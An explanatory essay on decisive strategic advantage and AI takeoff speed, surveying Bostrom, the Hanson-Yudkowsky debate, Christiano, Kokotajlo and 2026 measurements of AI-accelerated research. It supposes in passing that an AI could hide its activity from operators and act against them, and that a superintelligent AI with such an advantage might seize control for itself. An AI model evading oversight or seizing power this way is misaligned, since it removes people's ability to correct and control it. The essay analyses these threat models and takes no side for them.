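# Decisive strategic advantage and the expected frontrunner in AI development

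## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the argument that one AI project would gain it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other sources of power so large that its holder could take control of the world. Writers on the long-term effects of AI use the term for the lead that the first project to build extremely capable AI might gain. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) of "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a party can have such an advantage and never use it.

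Being ahead falls far short of having a decisive strategic advantage. The bakery with the best bread in town leads the trade. It has the longest queue and can charge a little more, but the other bakeries stay in business. A bakery that owned the district's only mill would dominate the trade, even if it sold flour to everyone at a fair price, because it could decide each day who got any. In AI, the frontrunner is the project, company or state whose AI is the most capable at a given time. There is nearly always a frontrunner, and so far none has been able to give orders to its competitors, let alone to governments.

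The size of the lead a project would need for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that would overwhelm a world with nothing like it might give its owner very little advantage over three rivals running systems a few weeks older.

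After advanced AI arrives, one agent or group might hold controlling power, which is called a unipolar outcome, or several might keep comparable power, which is called a multipolar outcome. The most complete unipolar outcome is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Any of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

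Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In Bostrom's usage, a fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested an economic test, quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval, since output growing at 3 per cent a year takes more than two decades to double.

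### Where the idea comes from

In a 2006 journal note based on informal remarks from 2002, Bostrom proposed the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not. One of several possible routes was a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. He also pointed to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states, to better surveillance, and to the pressure for world government that a catastrophe might create.

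In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held the first long public debate over whether a single AI project might suddenly overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected machine intelligence to arrive much as farming and industry had, through many contributors whose advances leak and spread. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an AI that reached a certain point to start improving itself and then gain enormously in capability within one project. He called this "FOOM" and credited the underlying idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good.

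Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would speed up the building of computer tools. The team produced the mouse and working hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing much of anything. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the important variable, which was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. Engelbart's tools did little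 to improve his team, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the system that will make the next round of changes.

Hanson gave a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to put the chance at over 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if the FOOM took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. Their debate had shifted from how AI improves to whether outsiders can respond in time, and much of the later dispute has been about that second question.

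*Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits *Superintelligence* with coining the term "decisive strategic advantage". In the book's fifth chapter, Bostrom asks whether the frontrunner will get such an advantage, how many people would control the winning project, and whether the winner would go on to form a singleton. His answer depends on the speed of the takeoff, because the faster it is, the less likely that a second project is close behind when the first one finishes.

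Christiano replied in October 2014, in a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or wartime coalition. He also argued that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion dollars, which he noted in the comments would still be a modest fraction of total output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) later gave a general reason to expect a gradual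 transition: before anyone builds highly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that will already have transformed the world.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), written for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo assumed, like Christiano, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Even so, he gave a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that a few years' lead in such a period would be worth decades in a slower one.

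### The argument in seven steps

The reasoning that runs from a likely frontrunner to the neglect of multipolar outcomes can be laid out as a chain.

1. Some project leads.
2. AI improves so fast that a short clock-time lead (how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now) becomes a large capability gap (how much more the leader's AI can do at the same moment).
3. Followers do not close that gap in time, whether by theft, by imitation or by their own research.
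4. The leader can turn the gap into control over everyone else.
5. The leader does so.
6. A multipolar outcome is therefore improbable.
7. Multipolar outcomes are therefore less worth studying.

Steps 1 to 5 are claims about the world, and evidence from history, economics and AI development bears on them. Step 6 infers a probability from them. Step 7 is a claim about research priorities, which doesn't follow from facts about AI without a further premise about what makes a question worth researching. Someone could accept steps 1 to 6 and reject step 7, or think multipolar outcomes are quite likely but that research could do little about them.

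Hardly anyone disputes that some project leads, so the argument depends mainly on the next four steps, all of which must hold. If someone gives each of the first five steps a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the steps before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The conclusion is then less likely than not, despite fairly high confidence in each step. This does not make a multipolar outcome 67 per cent likely, because the world could become unipolar by other routes. For instance, states might agree by treaty to set up a world authority without any of them ever having been far ahead.

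The participants disagree about different steps of the argument. Hanson doubted that improvement would be concentrated enough in one project to turn a short lead into a vast gap, and Christiano's 10,000-fold figure measures how vast that gap would have to be. Kokotajlo and Christiano both start from a gradual takeoff, so they disagree mostly about whether followers catch up.

The argument has a more recent form in which the leader is usually a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI to take over most of the work of AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. They expect the leader's AI to produce new weapons and defences, and the leader to be able to neutralise its rivals easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes at length, thinks it plausible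 that a lead of only months could be decisive. The doctrine also assumes that the people who build such a system will keep it under their control, which Yudkowsky would not have granted by default. If they do not, the AI itself may hold the decisive advantage.

### One AI, many hands

Grace pointed out that very capable AI need not produce a "leader" in the sense the chain suggests, a single party with a single set of goals. All the copies of an AI program might together be able to do far more than the rest of humanity, yet the program might have no strategic advantage, because different parties control the copies and use them for different ends. Grace thought this was the usual outcome for technologies. A company might, for example, sell versions of its AI to a great many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. In a sense that company's AI would have taken over the world, but the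 agents doing the work would be acting for much of society.

Comparing the total capability of AI with that of humanity therefore cannot show that anyone could take control, because that also depends on who commands the copies and whether the copies act together. Bostrom had in mind an AI whose parts all serve the same ends, with no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe, whereas Grace had in mind a product with customers. Which picture is more accurate depends partly on whether the developer sells the AI or hoards it. Grace doubted that developers would agonise over this choice, since one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances. In Grace's example, a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it back to seek power alone.

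Separate owners are not a complete safeguard, however. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky feared even a takeoff spread over many AIs, because they might coordinate easily and exclude humans from the legal system's protection. Hanson thought AIs would hesitate to break a legal order that also protected them. If Yudkowsky is right, copies that start as separate strategic units could come to act as a single unit.

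The same question arises about the humans in charge. Bostrom distinguished the number of people who build a system from the number whose wishes govern it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. They worked under the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Grace wrote that the United States might have dominated the world with its atomic bombs, but that this would have been very hard for any small group inside the project.

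### Having the advantage and using it

The atomic bomb also shows how an advantage can be lost without being used. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to strike any country that started a nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both urged. Instead, in 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The American advantage may never have been decisive. One participant in Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, so losing a few cities might not have broken it.

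Bostrom listed reasons why a human organisation might hold back from using a decisive strategic advantage: its members fear one another as well as the enemy, the outcome is uncertain, the death toll may be appalling, and most people will not risk everything they have for a chance at more. He thought these restraints would be weaker in a superintelligent AI, which might see its prospects more clearly and have no factions to worry about. It is therefore easier to argue that an AI with such an advantage would use it to seize control for itself than to argue that a government or company would use one.

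Kokotajlo suggested that a project that had made its AI safe might use its advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, rather than to take over the world. This might still lead to a singleton by Bostrom's definition, if the body enforcing the ban became able to solve the world's other coordination problems and stop anyone from challenging it.

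## How the speed of takeoff sets the size of the leader's advantage

Step 2 of the argument, in which a short lead becomes a large capability gap, depends on how fast AI improves. In an industry whose products improve by a few per cent a year, a three-month lead gives little advantage. But if AI went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, a developer with a three-month lead would finish its takeoff more than two months before the follower began its own.

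Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. Two independent projects are unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but several could go through a slow one at once without any getting far ahead. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could have either result. Bostrom thought that a machine that became superintelligent some months before any other might have enough time to deal with potential rivals and form a singleton.

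To estimate the gap between AI projects, Nick Bostrom looked at past technology races, in which the runner-up typically followed the leader by a few months to a few years. The United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test in New Mexico. Both gaps are longer than a two-week takeoff and shorter than a twenty-year one. A one-year takeoff would end before the second project began its own if the gap were as long as the atomic one, but not if it were as short as the satellite one.

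The American satellite programme suffered little lasting harm from coming second, because Sputnik could not be used to build better satellites. Bostrom's argument depends on the technology contributing to its own improvement.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, which is high when a given effort brings little improvement. The equation has no units and is more a way of sorting considerations than a law, but it does show that low recalcitrance alone won't produce a fast takeoff, since somebody or something must also supply the effort.

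At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Some are employed by the project, and many more work elsewhere, making the project's chips and publishing research that it can use. As the AI gets better, it does more of the work itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own efforts drive most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain adds to the effort that produces the next one.

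Bostrom also gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low around human level. Programmers might spend a long time missing only one key insight, so that when they found it the AI would jump from below human level to far above it. A project might own much more hardware than its new program needed, and so could run many copies at once. A program that had just learned to read well would have access to a large part of human knowledge in digital form. He also thought people overestimate how hard it is to get from the level of a dull person to that of a genius, because the difference looks enormous to other people but may be small on a scale that includes other kinds of mind. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

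Grace set out the chapter's reasoning for her reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, but she did not think it was sound. One participant in the same discussion objected that spare hardware and unread text would each give a single boost, and that AI developers had probably used up both already. Fast growth in hardware generally would help every software project, not just AI. The argument therefore depended mostly on the expected surge in optimization power.

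Grace also argued that before the crossover, when most of a project's improvement still comes from outside, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. A project can't get far ahead by using chips and papers that its competitors can also get. On this view, the gap starts to widen only when the leader's own AI does much of the research and the leader keeps the results to itself.

### From months to multiples

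The effect of takeoff speed on a lead is easy to calculate if "capability" means something that can double, such as the amount of useful work a project gets for each dollar it spends. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower moves along the same curve *L* months behind. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every six months, a leader with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The same lead makes the leader 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and 64 times if it doubles every half-month. In each case, the follower makes the same discoveries in the same order, three months later.

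Under steady doubling the ratio stays the same for as long as the lead does. A project 1.4 times as capable as its rival this year will be 1.4 times as capable next year, although both will have improved fourfold. (The formula takes the lead in months as given, and a follower that is also speeding up may cover the distance in less time.)

When growth is faster than exponential, a fixed lead in time gives the leader a growing advantage in capability. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence doubles at a steady pace if optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate becomes proportional to the square of intelligence, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability at time *t* is then proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives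 an infinite value. When the leader is *s* months from that date and the follower is *L* months behind, the ratio of their capabilities is 1 + L/s. A three-month lead therefore gives the leader 1.25 times the follower's capability with a year to go, 2 times with three months to go, 4 times with one month to go and about 31 times with three days to go.

This gives a precise sense to the claim that a project just behind may be far inferior when the first one finishes, even though an observer comparing the two a year earlier would have called them close. The curve won't actually reach infinity, because at some point a shortage of chips, energy or further ideas will flatten it. The leader would slow down first, and the follower would then narrow the gap. How large the gap gets before that depends on how far the curve climbs before it flattens.

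Grace asked her readers why intelligence should behave differently from money, which people also invest to get more of, and which usually grows at a steady rate. One answer was that using intelligence to redesign intelligence is a new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This suggests that growth rates can change, but it gives no reason to expect the change to happen inside one project, since the Industrial Revolution was spread over thousands of firms.

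### Small insights and a 10,000-fold gain

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that a sudden lead was unlikely because a single insight into how to design a system very rarely makes a large difference to what the system can do. If each insight raises productivity by 1 per cent, a project would need about 926 insights that nobody else had to become 10,000 times as productive. At 10 per cent each, the project would still need 97. A small team could not easily find that many before others found, bought or copied them. But if some insights double productivity, 14 of those would be enough.

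Such arguments grew into a wider view that other projects will always be only slightly behind the frontrunner and that coalitions will form to offset its lead. Kokotajlo paraphrased the view this way before trying to answer it.

Christiano's billion-dollar team needed a 10,000-fold gain in capability, which takes a little over 13 doublings. By the ratio formula, if everyone else is three months (13 weeks) behind, the team gets that advantage only if capability doubles about once a week. With a year's lead, it would need a doubling about every four weeks.

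One reader of Grace's post thought the requirement was too strong, because instead of matching most of the world's output, a project might only need to defeat the world's armies, or it might steal what others produced. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected AI to be better suited to production than to war, so he thought a state was more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to rob everyone else and get away with it.

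Christiano did allow that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if the ability to do AI research suddenly went from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it. The change would have to be both fast and unexpected, and he thought this not too likely. Since then, investors have been revaluing AI in view of one another. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Growth like this makes the leading companies much richer, but it also gives their competitors and governments plenty of notice.

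It also makes a billion dollars a poor estimate of a leading AI project's budget. The largest developers in 2026 have budgets closer to a hundred billion dollars a year, and a project with a bigger budget needs a smaller productivity gain to reach the ten trillion dollars implied by Christiano's figures.

| Yearly budget | Gain needed to equal $10 trillion | Doublings | Doubling time if the lead is 3 months | Doubling time if the lead is 12 months |
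|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 7 days | 27 days |
| $10 billion | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 9 days | 37 days |
| $100 billion | 100-fold | 6.6 | 14 days | 55 days |

A budget a hundred times larger halves the number of doublings needed, so capability has to double every two weeks instead of every week. Raising the target by half to allow for growth in the world economy since 2014 would add only about 0.6 of a doubling. The requirement is still severe, but it changes much less than the budget does, because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the gain.

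Spending is a rough proxy here, because much of an AI company's budget goes on serving customers and some of the chips it buys will be used for research years later. The result depends more on which opponents the leader is compared with. To do as much AI research as three equally rich rivals combined, a company would need a threefold gain in capability, or about 1.6 doublings. A three-month lead would be enough if capability doubled about every eight weeks. Matching rivals' research falls well short of controlling them, but it might be how a lead starts to grow. Christiano's calculation therefore makes an immediate takeover look very hard, but it is a weaker argument against a leader pulling away from other AI companies first and taking on the rest of the world later.

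### Can a small improvement have a large effect?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage, in a discussion they later made public. He accepted that slightly worse versions of any very powerful AI would come first, but denied that this meant much. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80 per cent slower than their successful aircraft.

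Yudkowsky thought Christiano was too quick to infer similar ability from similar technology, and similar effects from similar ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Effects can also depend on thresholds outside the machine. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, but might act against them once it could hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little if approval and manufacturing still took months. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to keep growing at around 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ended that world, with no period of 30 per cent growth beforehand as a warning.

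Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain design as humans but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had already answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A process can improve smoothly at what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly, and AI developers do select for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small number of genetic changes still gave humans a huge range of new abilities at once. Designs with that property therefore exist, and an AI project might come across one whether or not it was looking.

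Yudkowsky's examples refute the general rule that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have nearly as much effect as the full technology. They don't show how often AI development will run into a threshold of this kind, or whether only one project will be past it. The second question matters a great deal for a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, a threshold between them could make the difference decisive. But if capability is doubling every six months, the follower will cross that threshold three months after the leader, unless the leader has used the time to stop the follower.

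### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Before AI did much research, estimates of takeoff speed had to come from models. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated AI as a kind of capital that can replace research labour. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, his main forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that superintelligence would follow within another year.

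One of Davidson's worked examples shows how such speed could arise. He supposed that 20,000 researchers currently take two years to double the quality of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. If ideas become a hundred times harder to find by the time AI can do the work of any human, a doubling will then take 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes vastly more computation than running it, so a developer could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. Those copies would complete the first doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's own figure was about a month. A three-month lead would be worth a 64-fold advantage if doublings took two weeks, and an 8-fold advantage if they took a month. The example also lends new support to Bostrom's point about spare hardware, since the machines needed for training would be free for other work once training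 ended.

The example assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in one another's way or waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson's full model includes penalties for both, and the explosion disappears if either penalty is set high enough.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over AI research completely and the supply of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which they call *r*. When *r* is above 1, better software adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first took a month, all the rest would take about eight more months under this formula. At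 an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR measured AI progress directly, spending 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating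 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Doubling the speed of progress halves *d*, which squares the leader's ratio. A three-month lead that previously gave a ratio of 1.4 would then give a ratio of 2.

It is less clear how reliable the twofold figure is. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The technology writer Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's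 public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If Naam is right, part of what METR measured is a follower catching up, which is weak evidence of how fast a leader could pull ahead.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1, or about 40 per cent of total current progress. This calculation is crude because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, but it puts Anthropic short of Bostrom's crossover. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make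 the most important contributions to training on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar division of labour. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four to eight hours. The mix of tasks that researchers gave the agents may have changed during the year, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. Researchers said the main ideas behind the company's latest models had still come mostly from people.

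Taken at face value, these results allow a rough estimate of *d*. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had done in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. A second estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the frontier on OpenAI's internal version of the index has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can do in benchmark tests. That implies a doubling every 3.7 months, so a three-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in task length.

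Naam himself thinks such conversions overstate what the models can do. He calculates that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while benchmark trends imply tasks more than thirty times as long. Christiano's calculation also requires useful work per dollar, which task length does not measure. An agent that can handle tasks twice as long might be worth slightly more to its owner or much more.

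The evidence so far fits a slow or moderate takeoff better than a fast one. AI does a large share of AI research before it can do all of it, as Christiano expected, and progress is speeding up over months and years. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test against this evidence, because he also expected precursors, and smooth progress so far is compatible with AI crossing a threshold next year.

The measurements also don't establish whether the acceleration will be self-reinforcing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Mowshowitz thinks the results suggest that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take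 up a growing share of researchers' effort and slow the rest, with computing power as a further limit. A billion-dollar team with a three-month lead would meet Christiano's requirement if capability doubled every week. If capability now doubles every six months, progress would have to become 26 times as fast to reach that pace. For a hundred-billion-dollar company to meet the requirement, progress would have to become about 13 times as fast.

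## Whether a lead lasts when all progress speeds up

A three-month lead gives a larger advantage in capability when capability doubles faster, but only if the follower is still three months behind when the fast growth arrives. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a decisive strategic advantage was possible in a gradual takeoff, assuming that a lead could stay the same length while everything else sped up. He later decided this assumption was a mistake and withdrew the argument.

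Kokotajlo began the argument with war, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thought that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of around 1910. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and the comparison leaves out supplies. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody there was making.

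He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was decisive at the speed of the Industrial Revolution, a 3-year lead should be decisive when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years, or under four months, when it is a hundred times as fast. Leads of that length are common in technology. The Soviet Union was four years behind on the atomic bomb despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project.

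Critics had told Kokotajlo that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas and either publish them for everyone to use or hoard them. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the biggest hoard can use its own secrets and everything the others publish, so it has more ideas than any rival and progresses fastest, even if the others together discover far more.

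This works only if the project keeps its hoard secret and stays solvent. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. DeepMind's parent was then supporting it at a loss of roughly a billion dollars a year. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought this was because whole economies leak much more than single projects do. Rivals might pool their research against the leader, but he thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, and that a coalition that managed it would in effect be a single project with its own decisive advantage.

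In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" with the first a year ahead of the second, and leaks and sales later cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, although his own multiples give 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range, 5 years, is well short of the 30 he thought decisive.

### Ideas and years

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which he wrote that he had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in time. Many commenters had attacked his claim that a lead could last for years, but as far as he could tell none had spotted this error. The two kinds of lead are related by a simple division:

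clock-time lead = ideas the follower lacks / ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas to itself. The leader has 110 ideas and the follower 100, and each stock grows continuously at 10 per cent a year. The follower will reach 110 ideas in ln(1.1)/0.1, or about 0.95 years. After ten years the leader has about 299 ideas and the follower 272, so the gap has grown from 10 ideas to 27. After twenty years it is 74. The follower remains about 0.95 years behind the leader throughout.

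The clock-time lead also stays the same if growth accelerates, however explosively, provided that each project's acceleration comes from its own ideas.

Now suppose that most ideas are public. The follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has a hoard of 100, which gives it a lead of one year. Then research everywhere becomes ten times as fast. The follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, so the leader's lead shrinks to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, even though nobody has stolen any of its ideas.

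Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the first is 9 metres ahead when the second sets off and 81 metres ahead twelve seconds later, but it is still three seconds ahead. Public progress is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the cars are 60 metres apart and travelling at 20 metres per second, the second is three seconds behind. If the wind then takes both to 60 metres per second, they are still 60 metres apart, but the second is only one second behind.

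A project that starts with a three-year lead shows how much this matters to the 2019 argument.

| Speed of progress | Lead needed | Lead if it keeps its length | Lead if the hoard stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Industrial Revolution | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3 years | 3 years | 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 years | 3 years | 0.03 years (11 days) |

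The original argument compared the second column with the third, which made acceleration seem to favor the leader. If the leader's hoard is unchanged, it has a tenth of the lead it needs at every speed. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

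When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo agreed that it might. He called his model "a bit janky" and said it would be a striking confirmation of the alternative if the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the growth in ideas produced per year. But his original figures already assume this. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year, a 3-year lead at 1,000 and a 0.3-year lead at 10,000 are all leads of 3,000 ideas. Counting in ideas therefore doesn't save the argument, because a project with a hoard of 300 still has to find another 2,700.

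The commenter's suggestion would help the leader more if a fixed, fairly small number of secrets were enough for control, however much everyone else knew. This is least plausible when the secrets are small improvements. If the leader's secret ideas double from 100 to 200 while public ideas grow from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap doubles, but the leader's advantage falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Measuring the advantage this way might understate the value of a single secret that defeats an enemy's defences.

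### How much of the progress the leader must make itself

Faster research can also help the leader add to its hoard of secret ideas. Kokotajlo gave the example of a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public sources. Suppose the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and hoards the 100 it finds itself, while the follower finds none of its own and gains only the 900 public ones. A one-year lead is then 900 secret ideas, and a leader that starts with 100 takes eight years to reach it. If the leader instead finds 300 of its 1,000 ideas in-house, the follower gains only 700 a year, and the leader has a one-year lead after two years.

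That second case assumes an idle follower. If the follower discovers and hoards 200 different ideas a year to the leader's 300, the gap grows by only 100 a year and the leader again needs eight years. So a large share of total progress isn't enough for the leader if its nearest rival's share is almost as large.

In the review, Kokotajlo guessed that a decisive advantage was probable if 30 per cent of strategically relevant research happened inside a single corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation, but the toy model makes the figure look reasonable. If a takeoff produces as much progress as a century of industrial development, a 30-year lead amounts to about 30 per cent of all the ideas found during it. The takeoff's speed doesn't change this share, because a faster takeoff produces the same ideas in less time. If the takeoff produces two centuries'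 worth of progress, 15 per cent would be enough. These percentages are for the leader's hoard after subtracting the ideas that only the follower has found, and they assume that the hoard doesn't leak.

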